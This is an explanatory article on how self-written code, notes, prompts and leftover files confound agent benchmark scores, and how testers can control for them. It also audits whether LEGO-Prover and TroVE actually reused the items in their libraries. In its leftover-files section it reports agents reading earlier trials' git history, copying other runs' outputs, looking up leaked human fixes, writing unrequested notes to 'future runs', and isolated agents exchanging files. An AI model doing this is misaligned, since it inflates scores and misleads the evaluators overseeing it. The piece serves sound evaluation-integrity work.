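# Self-written code, notes and prompts as a confound in agent evaluations, and how to control for them

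## What carries over between runs, and what a score then measures

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in many steps. At each step, the model reads the current state, chooses an action such as running a command or clicking a link, and sees the result. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check for success, and usually report the share of tasks that each agent solves. In the simplest design, the agent starts every task with only its instructions. Many agents now save programs that worked, write down lessons after a failure, or revise their own instructions, and carry what they wrote into later tasks. A later attempt that uses this material may score higher even though the model has not changed, and a reader who sees only the two scores can easily conclude that the model has improved. The material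 is therefore a confound, a factor that affects the outcome alongside the cause under study, so that their effects are hard to separate.

### The parts of an agent and the things it writes

The *model* is the trained neural network. The *harness*, or scaffold, is the program around it, which supplies prompts, tools and memory and carries out the actions the model chooses. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at time *t* as a pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θₜ is the model's numerical parameters and Σₜ is the scaffold, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The paper treats anything else that builds up while the agent works, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished plan, as temporary state, which the system typically discards when the task ends. An agent can therefore change durably through new parameters or a new scaffold.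 Self-written notes and code change only the scaffold.

A *task* is a single problem with defined inputs and a success criterion. A *run* is one execution of the agent from a cleared context to its last action, typically one attempt at one task. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". The guide also points out that testing an agent always tests the harness and the model together. A leaderboard score listed under a model's name therefore measures both.

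A *self-written artefact* is anything a model writes in one run that a later run can use. This excludes tools and instructions written by humans, and scratch work that is lost when the run ends. A *fresh run* starts with no access to anything from earlier runs, while a *carry-over run* can use their artefacts. Building up a stock of artefacts takes many runs. A *growth run* is one complete pass through a set of tasks to help build that stock.

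Code is the most tangible kind of artefact. Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, keeps a growing collection of executable routines, and a routine for collecting wood would be a typical entry. A stored collection from which later runs retrieve entries is a *library*. Libraries can also hold lemmas, small proved statements for use in larger proofs: an agent that has once proved that the sum of two even numbers is even can cite the result next time. A *skill* is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a kind of task, say a page on a company's expense form with a script that adds up the receipts. (Ren and colleagues use "skill" more widely, for any reusable update that an agent makes to itself.)

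A *playbook* is a list of lessons that the agent writes after tasks and reads in its prompt on later ones. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) quotes an entry from an agent that operates apps by writing code. Its rule for the command that closes a task was to "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument". Prompt edits go further because the model rewrites its standing instructions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), small Qwen models started from a one-sentence instruction for sorting questions or solving arithmetic problems and proposed new versions of it. Harness edits change the program around the model. Live-SWE-agent, another system in the survey by Ren and colleagues, adds tools to its own harness while repairing software.

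### Three claims behind one rising score

If an agent with a memory works through a few hundred tasks and its success rate rises from 50 to 60 per cent, at least three claims are consistent with the increase.

One possible reading of a higher score is that the model has become more capable. If so, it should also score higher in a fresh run, without its saved code, notes and prompts. This reading cannot be right if the model's parameters have not changed, but people who compare scores from different reports often cannot check what each agent had in its memory.

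Another possibility is that the system as a whole has learned something that transfers. If so, the artefacts should raise success on *held-out tasks*, which played no part in writing or selecting them. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), memory that an agent built from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 points. The gain appeared only where the unseen tasks still produced the kind of failure that the memory repaired. On a set of airline customer-service tasks that did not produce such failures, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

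The remaining claim is that the system has stored answers or methods for these particular tasks. A file with the solution to puzzle 17 raises the score only on that puzzle. A note on where to find the refund form on one shop's website is a milder case, because it helps with every refund on that site, though with nothing outside it.

Transfer and task-specific storage differ by degree, and which one a test shows depends on how far the held-out tasks are from the tasks that produced the artefacts. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, let models with frozen parameters build up tools, skills and notes over repeated games, then tested them at two distances from those games. In Go on a small board, Claude Fable 5 went from 20 to 80 per cent in new games at the training difficulty, and from 0 to 50 per cent against stronger opponents. Across models, gains against the stronger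 opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) observes that researchers have mainly evaluated memory-based agents within a single benchmark or domain. Such narrow tests can miss harm. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that many self-written lessons helped on tasks close to their source but hurt on others, and that broad, vaguely scoped lessons did the most harm.

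### What the difference between two scores contains

Pham and colleagues have a convenient notation. Let *y*(*x*, *S*), a number between 0 and 1, be the agent's success on task *x* when it has the material *S* from earlier runs. The value of *S* is the mean success,

V(S) = E[y(x, S)],

where the average runs over tasks and over the randomness of the agent. With no artefacts *S* is the empty set, so V(∅) is mean success in a fresh run. With a stock of artefacts *P*, V(P) is mean success in a carry-over run, and the artefacts help only if V(P) > V(∅). Pham and colleagues define the quantity for lessons in a prompt, but *P* can equally be a library or an edited harness.

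Many rising curves compare early tasks, which the agent attempted with an empty memory, with late tasks, which it attempted with a full one. They don't estimate V(P) − V(∅), because nobody measured V(∅) on the late tasks. The proper comparison is an *ablation*, a rerun with one component removed and everything else kept the same. Here, the same model and harness attempt the same tasks without *P*.

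Even that clean difference does not identify a cause, because it is the total effect of making *P* available, by whatever route. It leaves out the resources used to produce *P*, and it would be just as large if *P* contained the answers to the test. It also applies only to one particular *P*, and a second growth run might have produced a worse one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their own results do not separate the benefit of experience from that of the computation used to develop the artefacts. In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) call the general problem performance attribution.

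### Rival explanations for a rise

Besides useful learning, the following can each produce a higher score, and several can operate at once.

- Extra computation. The system has spent additional computation on earlier tasks and on writing its artefacts, and an unchanged model often does better with a larger allowance. The matching control is a *compute-matched baseline*, a fresh agent that may spend as much in total as the artefact system.
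- Retries with feedback. An agent that finds out that it has failed and then attempts the same task again will solve more tasks, whether or not it keeps notes.
- Stored answers. The artefacts contain the solution to a test task, or to a near copy of it, and the later run looks it up.
- More text in the prompt. An added page of advice may change how long the model deliberates or how it formats its answer, whatever the page is about. A *placebo artefact*, text of the same length and form without the relevant content, tests for this. The effect can also be negative, since irrelevant text can distract a model.
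- Selection on a noisy score. If the system keeps whichever version scored best on a small set of tasks, it partly keeps the version that was lucky on that set.
- A lucky growth run. Chance in the first few tasks shapes the first few notes, which shape everything after them, and a researcher who grows one stock of artefacts sees one draw from a wide distribution.
- Easier later tasks. The curve rises because the tasks at the end of the sequence are simpler.
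- Files left behind by accident. A later run finds the output of an earlier one on disk, although nobody meant the agent to have a memory.

Some of these effects are as large as the gains reported for self-improving systems. On four websites from WebArena, a benchmark of browsing tasks, the agent without memory in *Hippo* (2026) succeeded in 64.3 per cent of single attempts and solved 73.6 per cent of tasks at least once in eight attempts. The paper concludes that a self-evolving method must beat direct retries under the same feedback for its gain to be meaningful. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) likewise argues that agents that edit their harness should be compared with a baseline of test-time scaling, which is extra computation when answering. Equal budgets for the current task do not fully control for earlier runs. *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents for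 robotics, notes that in its own comparison the experience that went into an inherited library remains part of the system's history.

Some gains remain when token budgets are similar. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) reports 69.5 per cent success for an agent that revised its skills over three rounds, against 62.8 per cent for three independent attempts by the baseline. The skill-writing agent used slightly fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), 94.75 million against 103 million. Blind repetition and token count are therefore poor explanations for the gain. Retrying with feedback could still explain it, because the revising agent had information about what went wrong in earlier attempts and the baseline did not.

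Picking the rewrite with the highest score on a noisy test tends to overstate how good it is. If four rewrites of an instruction each have a true accuracy of 50 per cent and are scored on 16 items, the standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16), or 12.5 points. The largest of four independent normal errors is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above zero, so the winner will appear roughly 13 points better than it is. Real rewrites are not independent, and a loop repeats the selection many times on the same items. Hu and Tang measured the result in loops that kept any rewrite with a higher score. At the end, the score on the selection items exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the loop had 16 items to select on, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

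Chance in the growth run and the order of tasks matter too. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiments three times. On WebArena's tasks for the software platform GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank, a system that stores general insights from earlier attempts. WebArena's default order runs from easy to hard, which would make a learning agent look worse over time, the opposite of the usual worry. But the order also changed what the agent learned. ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points over the memoryless agent in the default order, a difference too small to be statistically significant over three runs, and lost 4.5 points when they shuffled the tasks.

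Comparing an agent with a fresh one on the same sequence of tasks controls for drifting difficulty, because easier tasks at the end would raise both scores. *Homer* (2026) makes this comparison for a system that answers questions about long videos. Accuracy was 27.4 per cent with the skill library switched off and 30.6 per cent with it on, and the gap widened over the sequence.

Readers may struggle to tell which of these explanations a study ruled out. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) coded published claims of self-improvement for controls such as held-out evaluation and a budget-matched comparator. Codings of the same papers agreed only 67 per cent of the time on whether a study had a budget-matched comparator (κ = 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

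### Two models and a folder of notes

Notes saved from earlier runs can distort a ranking. In an invented example, a company tests models A and B in the same harness on the same set of office tasks, which is large enough that chance plays no role. Model A has already worked through 200 similar tasks, and its notes are still in the memory folder. Model B starts fresh. Model A solves 71 per cent of the tasks and model B 64 per cent, so A ranks first. An engineer then empties the folder and tests A again to see how much of its lead came from the notes.

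| | Fresh, V(∅) | With own notes from 200 tasks, V(P) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 55 | 71 |
| Model B | 64 | not measured |

With both models fresh, B leads by 9 points. The lead of 7 points on the original list splits into two parts:

V_A(P) − V_B(∅) = [V_A(P) − V_A(∅)] + [V_A(∅) − V_B(∅)] = 16 − 9 = 7.

The notes contributed 16 points. The models themselves differ by 9 points in the other direction, and the original list concealed this completely.

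The empty cell also matters, because the three measured numbers can't establish whether A or B is better after 200 tasks. If B with notes from the same 200 tasks would reach 80 per cent, B is better under either condition. If it would reach only 67, B is better on the first day and A is better after 200 tasks. Such reversals also happen in real evaluations. In the board games of Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol began below Claude Opus 4.8 and ended above it, so their ranking depends on when the tester tests them.

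### A confound relative to a claim

The 71 per cent figure is correct, but the company misinterpreted it. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adopt the view from psychological testing that validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score, not to the test. In their scheme, anyone who draws an inference from a measurement has to state and defend the further assumptions it depends on. The conclusion that A is the better model assumes that both models started with the same material, which they did not. Predicting that A with its notes will solve about 71 per cent of the company's office tasks only requires the notes in service to resemble those in the test, which may well be true.

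Someone buying the whole system may therefore want V(P). For that buyer, the 55 per cent figure describes only the first day of use, and emptying the folder before the test would also be misleading. The buyer still has reason to worry about some of the rival explanations, because neither stored answers to benchmark tasks nor a lucky selection score will help with next month's work. If the notes help only because they make the model deliberate longer, the buyer still benefits and needs to ask only what the extra deliberation costs. A researcher who wants to know what the model can do has to rule out that explanation too.

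Anthropic's guide recommends that the agent in a test work roughly as it does in production, and that each trial start from a clean environment. These recommendations conflict only if the agent keeps notes in production. The tester then has to decide which notes count as part of the product, based on the claim being tested. A *frozen snapshot*, a copy of the stored artefacts that stays unchanged during the test, can satisfy both recommendations, because every trial starts from the same notes and the agent doesn't read anything written during another trial.

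## Leftover files: trials that read the work of earlier trials

An agent can benefit from its earlier runs even if nobody has given it a memory. In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks in internal evaluations by examining the git history from previous trials. Git, the version-control program that most software projects use, keeps saved versions of the project, called commits, in a hidden folder next to the code. Anyone who can open that folder can read them.

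Anthropic describes the case in one sentence. It doesn't say how large the effect was, which tasks and version of Claude were involved, or whether it reran the trials with the history removed. The case is still good evidence that work left over from earlier trials can raise scores in a professionally run evaluation.

### How a missed reset links the trials

Suppose an agent's benchmark task is to fix a bug in how a program reads dates, and the tester runs five trials to get a stable average.

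1. In trial 1, the agent edits the code, runs the tests and commits its repair, as a programmer would.
2. The harness scores the result and restores the project's visible files. It leaves the hidden git folder alone.
3. In trial 2, the model starts with an empty context and the original bug. It lists recent commits, a sensible first step in an unfamiliar project, and finds one titled "fix date parsing".
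4. It applies the same change. If the repair passed the tests in trial 1, it passes again.

Suppose the agent solves this task in 30 per cent of fresh runs, and that later trials always copy an earlier successful repair, while failed repairs neither help nor hurt. Trial *k* then fails only if the agent would have failed *k* times in a row without copying, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7ᵏ. Over five trials, the success rates are 30, 51, 66, 76 and 83 per cent. Their average is 61 per cent, about twice the true rate, although the agent got no better at repairing the bug.

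Leftover files distort measures of reliability more. One such measure, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* trials of a task succeed. Five fresh runs would all succeed 0.2 per cent of the time (0.3⁵), whereas the five linked trials all succeed whenever the first one does, which is 30 per cent of the time. The usual formula also understates the uncertainty of the average. It gives a standard deviation of 22 percentage points for five independent trials with a 61 per cent success rate, but the actual figure in this example is 36.

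Shared state can also make trials fail together. One trial may leave behind a full disk, a half-installed package or a faulty fix that later trials reuse. Anthropic lists leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources as causes of correlated failures. A tester who sees all five trials fail may conclude that the model can't do the task, when the first trial broke the environment for the other four.

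*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents try to improve on methods from machine-learning papers. The researchers report that an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, found the directories of five earlier runs and copied files that those runs had computed. They fixed the problem before their final runs.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that read the logs of an earlier study and the unfinished solution of a Claude run on another branch. The Codex run had its own working folder but shared a git database with other runs. The researchers discarded it and repeated it under stricter isolation. They also acknowledge that the six runs of their first study had shared one git database, so a later run could have read an earlier one's work. In the same project, Claude runs twice saved unrequested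 notes to their harness's long-term memory, addressed to "future runs on this repo". No later run loaded them, but only because the researchers never reused a folder path. The instructions had not explicitly forbidden either behavior.

### Leaked fixes are a separate problem

A better-known loophole also involves git history and is easy to confuse with Anthropic's case. Users of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real past bugs in open-source software, discovered that agents were searching the history for information about the future state of the code. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains how this works in a sister benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The task environment rewinds the project to a commit before the fix, but unless someone cleans it, the history still contains everything up to the day the benchmark's builders copied the project, so an agent can look up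 how a human programmer fixed the bug.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent solves a task with information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that it would lack in the realistic setting. The leaked fix is human-written reference material that was there before the first trial, so even a fresh run can exploit it. Commits from earlier trials are self-written artefacts, which the first trial can't benefit from.

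If first trials in newly built environments score higher with the full history than with a cleaned one, reference material is a likely cause. If scores rise only in later trials that share an environment, the agent's own leftovers are the more likely cause. Deleting the history removes both, so a drop in the score afterwards doesn't show which one had inflated it.

Leaked fixes can have a large effect. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, found that 63 per cent of successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the known fix. This figure doesn't show how much Claude gained from its own old commits in Anthropic's evaluations, because a human fix checked by the benchmark's builders is more useful to an agent than an earlier attempt that may have failed.

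According to CAISI, the SWE-bench project hosts logs and step-by-step records of leaderboard submissions, which community members later used to assess how far the loophole had affected results. CAISI also searched its own logs and found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed some future commits, but never the official fix for the bug it was working on. Opening the history is therefore weak evidence of copying, and a reviewer has to compare what the agent read with what it submitted. The same check would work for commits from earlier trials, but applying it to Anthropic's case would require the transcripts of the internal evaluations.

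Cursor deletes the git history before the agent starts, replaces it with a single commit, and restores the original only for scoring. This is thorough, but the agent can no longer read old commits to find out why code looks the way it does, as programmers often do. Superconductor, another software vendor, keeps the commits that lead up to the starting point and removes the rest, including git's log of recent positions and any data that no branch refers to. This also removes an earlier trial's commits if the harness has first moved the branch back to the starting point.

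### Where state survives

Version history is one of several places where an agent's work can remain after a trial. The table lists the main ones, with a reset and a check for each.

| Place | What a later trial may find | Reset | Check before the trial starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working directory | Solutions, logs, computed results | Discard the container and start from the same image | Compare file hashes with the image |
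| Version history | Commits and branches from earlier trials | Give each trial its own clean repository | List all branches and unreferenced commits |
| Package and build caches | Installed packages, compiled code, downloads | Restore the cache from the image | Compare installed versions and file hashes |
| User-level instruction and memory files | Lessons, preferences, standing instructions | Create a new user account with an empty home directory | Search the home directory and log the full starting prompt |
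| Installed skills | Instructions and scripts that an earlier trial saved | Install only the skills on a fixed list | Compare the installed skills with the list |
| Remote services | Records, uploads, messages, accounts | Restore the service or give each trial separate data | Read back the starting values |

The tester can also check all of these places at once by writing a harmless random word from inside one trial to every place the agent can reach, then searching for that word from inside the next trial.

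The user account is easy to overlook because it lies outside the project folder. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes an evaluation that tested which cloud provider agents chose when the prompt did not name one. The workspace ran under the user name "azureuser", and the agent picked Azure, Microsoft's own cloud. The testers could not tell whether the name had influenced the choice. The article recommends running evaluations in containers or virtual machines with known tool versions and a neutral user name, and saving a manifest with each result that records the operating system and the versions of the tools, model and harness. It also warns that coding agents update themselves, so the harness may change unnoticed between runs.

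Microsoft's list of hidden variables omits memory files, instruction files and skills. These are often stored in the same user account, so switching to a new account removes them along with the suggestive name. If an agent can write such files, its manifest should also list them with their hashes.

Remote services are harder to reset because work may continue after the agent has stopped. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed tool calls without a model, so the agent's behaviour could not vary. Run A sent a service a request to change a value after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Run B then started with fresh task files but used the same service. A's request changed the value scored in run B in 150 of 200 pairs, which was every pair with a delay above zero. Without a delay, B's own set-up overwrote the change. Storing each run's data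 separately brought the number to 0 of 200, as did waiting for A's request to finish before restoring and checking the value. The experiment shows that a reset can come too early, but not how often this happens in real benchmarks, because the counts depend on the delays that Casheekar and Tangirala chose.

Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documentation of ten deliberately chosen agent benchmarks. Eight explicitly described a reset or a decision to keep state, but only three gave explicit evidence for counting the runs separately. The other seven did not fully state which resources the reset covered or how it was verified. A single reviewer coded the documents, and private set-ups may have further safeguards.

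Incidents in 2026 suggest that testers need to verify that runs are isolated. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a UK AI Security Institute report in which one agent left instructions and other artefacts that later runs found and used. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages and files.

The grader can also leave data behind. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function replayed the reference solution in the database to compute the correct final state, then returned without undoing the changes. This also leaked reference material. An easy check, scoring the same finished attempt twice and requiring the same verdict, would have caught the problem.

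A reset can restore a used environment instead of an empty one. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests how coding agents cope with what other agents' failed attempts leave behind. On tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it replays a failed attempt in a fresh environment, saves a snapshot of the whole machine, including running programs, and starts every test run from its own copy of that snapshot. The same technique would work for comparisons that deliberately switch retained state on and off, like those of Xue and colleagues.

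### Restoring the prompt but keeping the memory

A tester may reset the part of an agent that is easiest to see and miss the rest. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tried this with an agent that had a self-description in its prompt and a persistent memory. The original description emphasised careful reasoning that acknowledges uncertainty, and an edited version emphasised short, decisive answers with few caveats. Tallam built up the memory by repeatedly exposing the agent to user preferences for speed and confidence and letting it decide what to store.

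The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. In each of four conditions, it answered five ambiguous workplace questions, such as whether to roll out a security patch on incomplete data. A larger model, gpt-4.1, scored the answers on five measures, three of which are shown in the table.

| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Match with current description |
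| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original | Kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Restoring the original description did not restore the original behaviour. Tallam measures what remained as a share of the full shift in style:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

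About two-thirds of the shift survived. Anyone who had inspected only the prompt would have taken the reverted agent for the control.

Why it survived is less clear. The memory could hold users' requests for speed, so the reverted agent's notes may have conflicted with its description, which called for caution. Tallam did not test an agent that met the same users under the original description. Such an agent might have become just as brisk, which would mean the edit had little to do with the result. The experiment is also very small, with one model, five questions and another model from the same company as judge. It measured the style of answers, not success on tasks, so it gives no estimate of how much a partial reset could raise a benchmark score.

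Tallam then ran a pilot of 240 answers from gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using a numerical distance between the meanings of two texts instead of a judge. This time the memory consisted of 50 generic technical questions and answers that neither model had written. Reverted answers were still about as far from the control answers as those with only the edited description (0.149 against 0.153 for gpt-4o-mini, and 0.145 against 0.130 for Claude Haiku 4.5). Since this memory was unrelated to the tasks, Tallam accepts that almost any added text might shift the answers by a similar amount. The pilot also doesn't show how far apart two answers to an identical prompt would have been, because it compared each control answer with itself, which always gives a distance of zero.

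## LEGO-Prover and TroVE: stored lemmas and functions that were hardly reused

LEGO-Prover (2023) and TroVE (2024) keep a library by design, unlike the agents in the previous section, which benefited from files that nobody meant them to have. LEGO-Prover stores proved lemmas, TroVE stores Python functions, and both scored higher on mathematics benchmarks than systems without a library. Other researchers later searched the records of both systems and found almost no stored items that had helped with more than one problem. Extra computation explains most of TroVE's gain, and probably most of LEGO-Prover's.

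### How LEGO-Prover grows its store of lemmas

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. The problems it works on come from miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems split equally into validation and test sets. Each problem has a formal statement and a proof in ordinary English, which the system must turn into a formal proof. Two groups of processes run in parallel and share a database.

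The *prover* works on the problems.

1. It rewrites the English proof as a list of small steps and proposes lemmas that might help. The proposals go into a store of requests.
2. It uses the proposals and the problem statement as search terms, retrieves a few proved lemmas from the lemma store, and puts them in its prompt.
3. It writes a complete Isabelle file, which may contain retrieved lemmas, new ones or neither. Isabelle checks the file, and fixed repair rules try to fill in steps that fail.
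4. Lemmas that pass go into the lemma store. The statements of those that fail go into the request store.

The *evolver* tries to prove the requested lemmas and generalizes those already in the library, for example by replacing specific numbers with variables. The system ran eight evolver processes for every three prover processes. It attempted each problem up to 100 times, in rounds, so that a lemma from one problem could help with any other in the next round. The library grew to 22,532 lemmas, and the evolver produced about nine in ten of them.

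LEGO-Prover solved 57.0 per cent of the validation problems and 50.0 per cent of the test problems, compared with 48.0 and 45.5 per cent for the best earlier system. The 57.0 per cent includes every problem solved in either of two runs, one using English proofs written by humans and the other using English proofs written by GPT-4. The better run alone solved 55.3 per cent. In an ablation with 50 attempts per problem, the system solved 50.4 per cent of the validation problems with its library and 47.1 per cent without it, a difference of eight problems. The gap widened as the library grew, which the paper took as evidence that the lemmas were improving the prover.

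### How TroVE chooses among 15 programs

Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TroVE*, had a model answer questions by writing short Python programs. One of their benchmarks was MATH, a collection of competition problems, of which they used 3,201. TroVE goes through the problems once and never learns whether an answer was right. For each problem it draws 15 programs from the model, five in each of three modes:

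- SKIP: write the program in ordinary Python.
- CREATE: write a new helper function and use it.
- IMPORT: use functions from the library.

TroVE runs the programs, discards any that crash, and takes the most common answer. If several programs tie, it prefers the one with the fewest operations. If the winning program contains a new function, TroVE adds it to the library. At regular intervals, TroVE deletes functions that it has used fewer than ½ log₁₀ *n* times after *n* problems. Between 100 and 10,000 problems, a function needs at least two uses to stay in the library.

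A majority vote can raise accuracy without any library. Suppose 4 of the 15 programs print the correct answer and the other 11 each print a different wrong one. A program picked at random would be right 27 per cent of the time, but the correct answer wins the vote.

Wang and colleagues compared TroVE with a baseline called PRIMITIVE, which writes only ordinary Python. TroVE was more accurate in all seven subjects of MATH when both used CodeLlama, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. In intermediate algebra, for example, accuracy rose from 5 to 11 per cent. They ran each experiment five times and reported the best run. Weighted by the number of problems in each subject, the published scores average about 14 per cent for PRIMITIVE and 22 per cent for TroVE.

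The original paper also had a second baseline, in which the model wrote a helper function for each problem but could not reuse it on others. This baseline averaged about 19 per cent, so well over half of the gain appeared without any reuse.

### Searching the logs

Separating use from reuse helps show what a library contributes. A proof *uses* a stored lemma if the lemma appears in it, and the system *reuses* the lemma if it also appears in a second solution. Suppose the prover requests a lemma for one problem, the evolver proves it, and the prover puts it into its proof of that problem. The lemma was useful, but the system has only split one problem into two steps and could have deleted the lemma straight afterwards without losing anything.

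Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, looked for lemma reuse in LEGO-Prover's published logs. The logs contain 495 solutions from the final, successful attempts on both problem sets, using English proofs written by humans and by GPT-4. For each lemma in the prover's prompts, they searched the solutions for its exact text, then for its name alone.

LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233, about 6 per cent, ever appeared in the prompt of a successful attempt. One lemma appeared verbatim in two solutions. Six lemma names appeared in two solutions, and no lemma or name appeared in three. The name count overstates reuse, because the prover sometimes kept a name but used it for a different lemma. In one case, the name of a lemma about (*a* + *b*)² for natural numbers was reused for a lemma about (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *c*) for real numbers.

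These counts are compatible with the *LEGO-Prover* paper, which found that retrieved lemmas helped with 24 per cent of 135 solved validation problems. In about half of those cases, some 16 problems, the prover copied a lemma directly. But the paper counted uses rather than reuse, and the audit found no lemma that appeared verbatim in more than one solution on that set.

TroVE's logs were unpublished, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran the system again and came within 2 percentage points of the reported accuracy. The final libraries held 15 functions, all in three of the seven subjects. Correct solutions reused only two of them, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice. That is 3 successful reuses in 3,201 questions, while TroVE's reported lead over PRIMITIVE is roughly 260 questions. The count excludes stored import statements such as "import math", which the model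 might have written anyway.

A search for copied text can miss some reuse. A lemma might have served as a worked example without any of its text appearing in the proof. LEGO-Prover's published logs also omit the evolver's work, where old lemmas may have helped to build new ones.

### Lemmas as worked examples

The *LEGO-Prover* paper argued that many lemmas help mainly as examples. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this by running the system with three newer OpenAI models (gpt-4o-mini, gpt-4o and o3-mini). They defined direct reuse as several solutions copying a lemma, and soft reuse as several solutions adapting it with small edits.

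Direct reuse was again absent. Of the 189 proofs the system found with gpt-4o-mini over three trials, 13 contained a retrieved lemma verbatim and 47 contained the name of one. No lemma appeared verbatim in solutions to more than one problem with any of the three models. One lemma's name did recur, but in a faulty step that the repair rules then replaced.

To measure soft use, the researchers split a lemma at its spaces into *N* tokens. They then found *d*, the smallest number of tokens that one must delete or replace so that the lemma appears, in order, within the proof. Insertions cost nothing, because a proof normally contains much more than one lemma. The score is

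soft use = 1 − *d*/*N*.

The paper defines the score as *d*/*N*, but in its examples and graphs a perfect copy scores 1, which fits 1 − *d*/*N* instead. On that scale, a 50-token lemma with two tokens changed scores 0.96.

One of the test problems asks for a proof that

(2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴) ··· (2⁶⁴ + 3⁶⁴) = 3¹²⁸ − 2¹²⁸.

The prover had retrieved a lemma with the general formula for *n* such factors and copied it almost exactly under a new name. That lemma scored 0.96. Two versions of a lemma stating that *k*¹² = (*k*⁶)² scored about 0.70, although the proof did not use their methods. A lemma about the function 4ˣ + 6ˣ + 9ˣ, mostly unrelated to the problem, still scored 0.38, presumably because Isabelle proofs share much of their vocabulary. The scores therefore need a comparison group.

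Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared the retrieved lemmas with others that the same model had written for the same set of problems but that the system had not retrieved for the prover. These resemble the retrieved lemmas in topic and style, but the prover cannot have copied them. A second comparison used unrelated human-written lemmas from a public archive. The researchers plotted the share of lemmas that scored at or above each possible threshold.

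When a match in one solution was enough, a larger share of retrieved lemmas than of other lemmas scored highly, so the prover did adapt what it read. The difference disappeared when the researchers required a match in two solutions. At a threshold of 0.7, the share of solved problems with soft reuse was within one standard deviation of zero. It reached zero at a threshold where 30 to 40 per cent of solved problems still showed soft use.

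Retrieval was partly responsible for the low reuse. Some problems shared no retrieved lemmas with any other problem, which made reuse by the prover impossible. The evidence against soft reuse is weaker than the evidence against copying, because the score would miss a proof that imitated a lemma's structure in different words.

### Switching off reuse and nothing else

LEGO-Prover's original ablation removed both the library of stored lemmas and the evolver, which repeatedly attempts lemmas that the prover has requested or failed to prove. Those attempts can help with a single problem even if nothing passes between problems. They also accumulate along with the lemmas, so either could explain the widening gap between the full and reduced systems.

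In a narrower ablation, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2024) gave each problem its own lemma store and request store. This kept the prover, the evolver and all the retries, but stopped problems from sharing lemmas or requests. They tested this setup on 12 randomly chosen validation problems, using gpt-4o-mini with 50 attempts per problem and two trials. The isolated version solved one problem fewer than the full system.

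They also read the proofs that only the full system had found. The only retrieved lemmas that might have mattered were *a*² ≥ 0 and a simple rearrangement of the quadratic equation. The prover had not copied the stored proof of either.

This is the right design, but the experiment is too small to settle much. Each of the 12 problems counts for about 8 percentage points, more than the 3.3-point difference in the original ablation, so the experiment could easily miss a real benefit of that size. The researchers also acknowledge that such a small set puts a library at a disadvantage, because there are few other problems where its contents could be reused.

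For TroVE, they switched off IMPORT mode, so the model never saw the library. The vote was still among 15 programs, 8 generated in SKIP mode and 7 in CREATE mode. The table gives the best of five runs for the four subjects they tested.

| Subject | TroVE, rerun (%) | Without IMPORT mode (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting and probability | 24 | 25 |
| Geometry | 6 | 5 |
| Intermediate algebra | 13 | 15 |
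| Number theory | 27 | 31 |

Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects when reuse became impossible, and the increase in mean accuracy over five runs was statistically significant in two. This experiment is larger than the one on LEGO-Prover, and its results make it very unlikely that reuse helped substantially in those subjects.

### The same budget for the baseline

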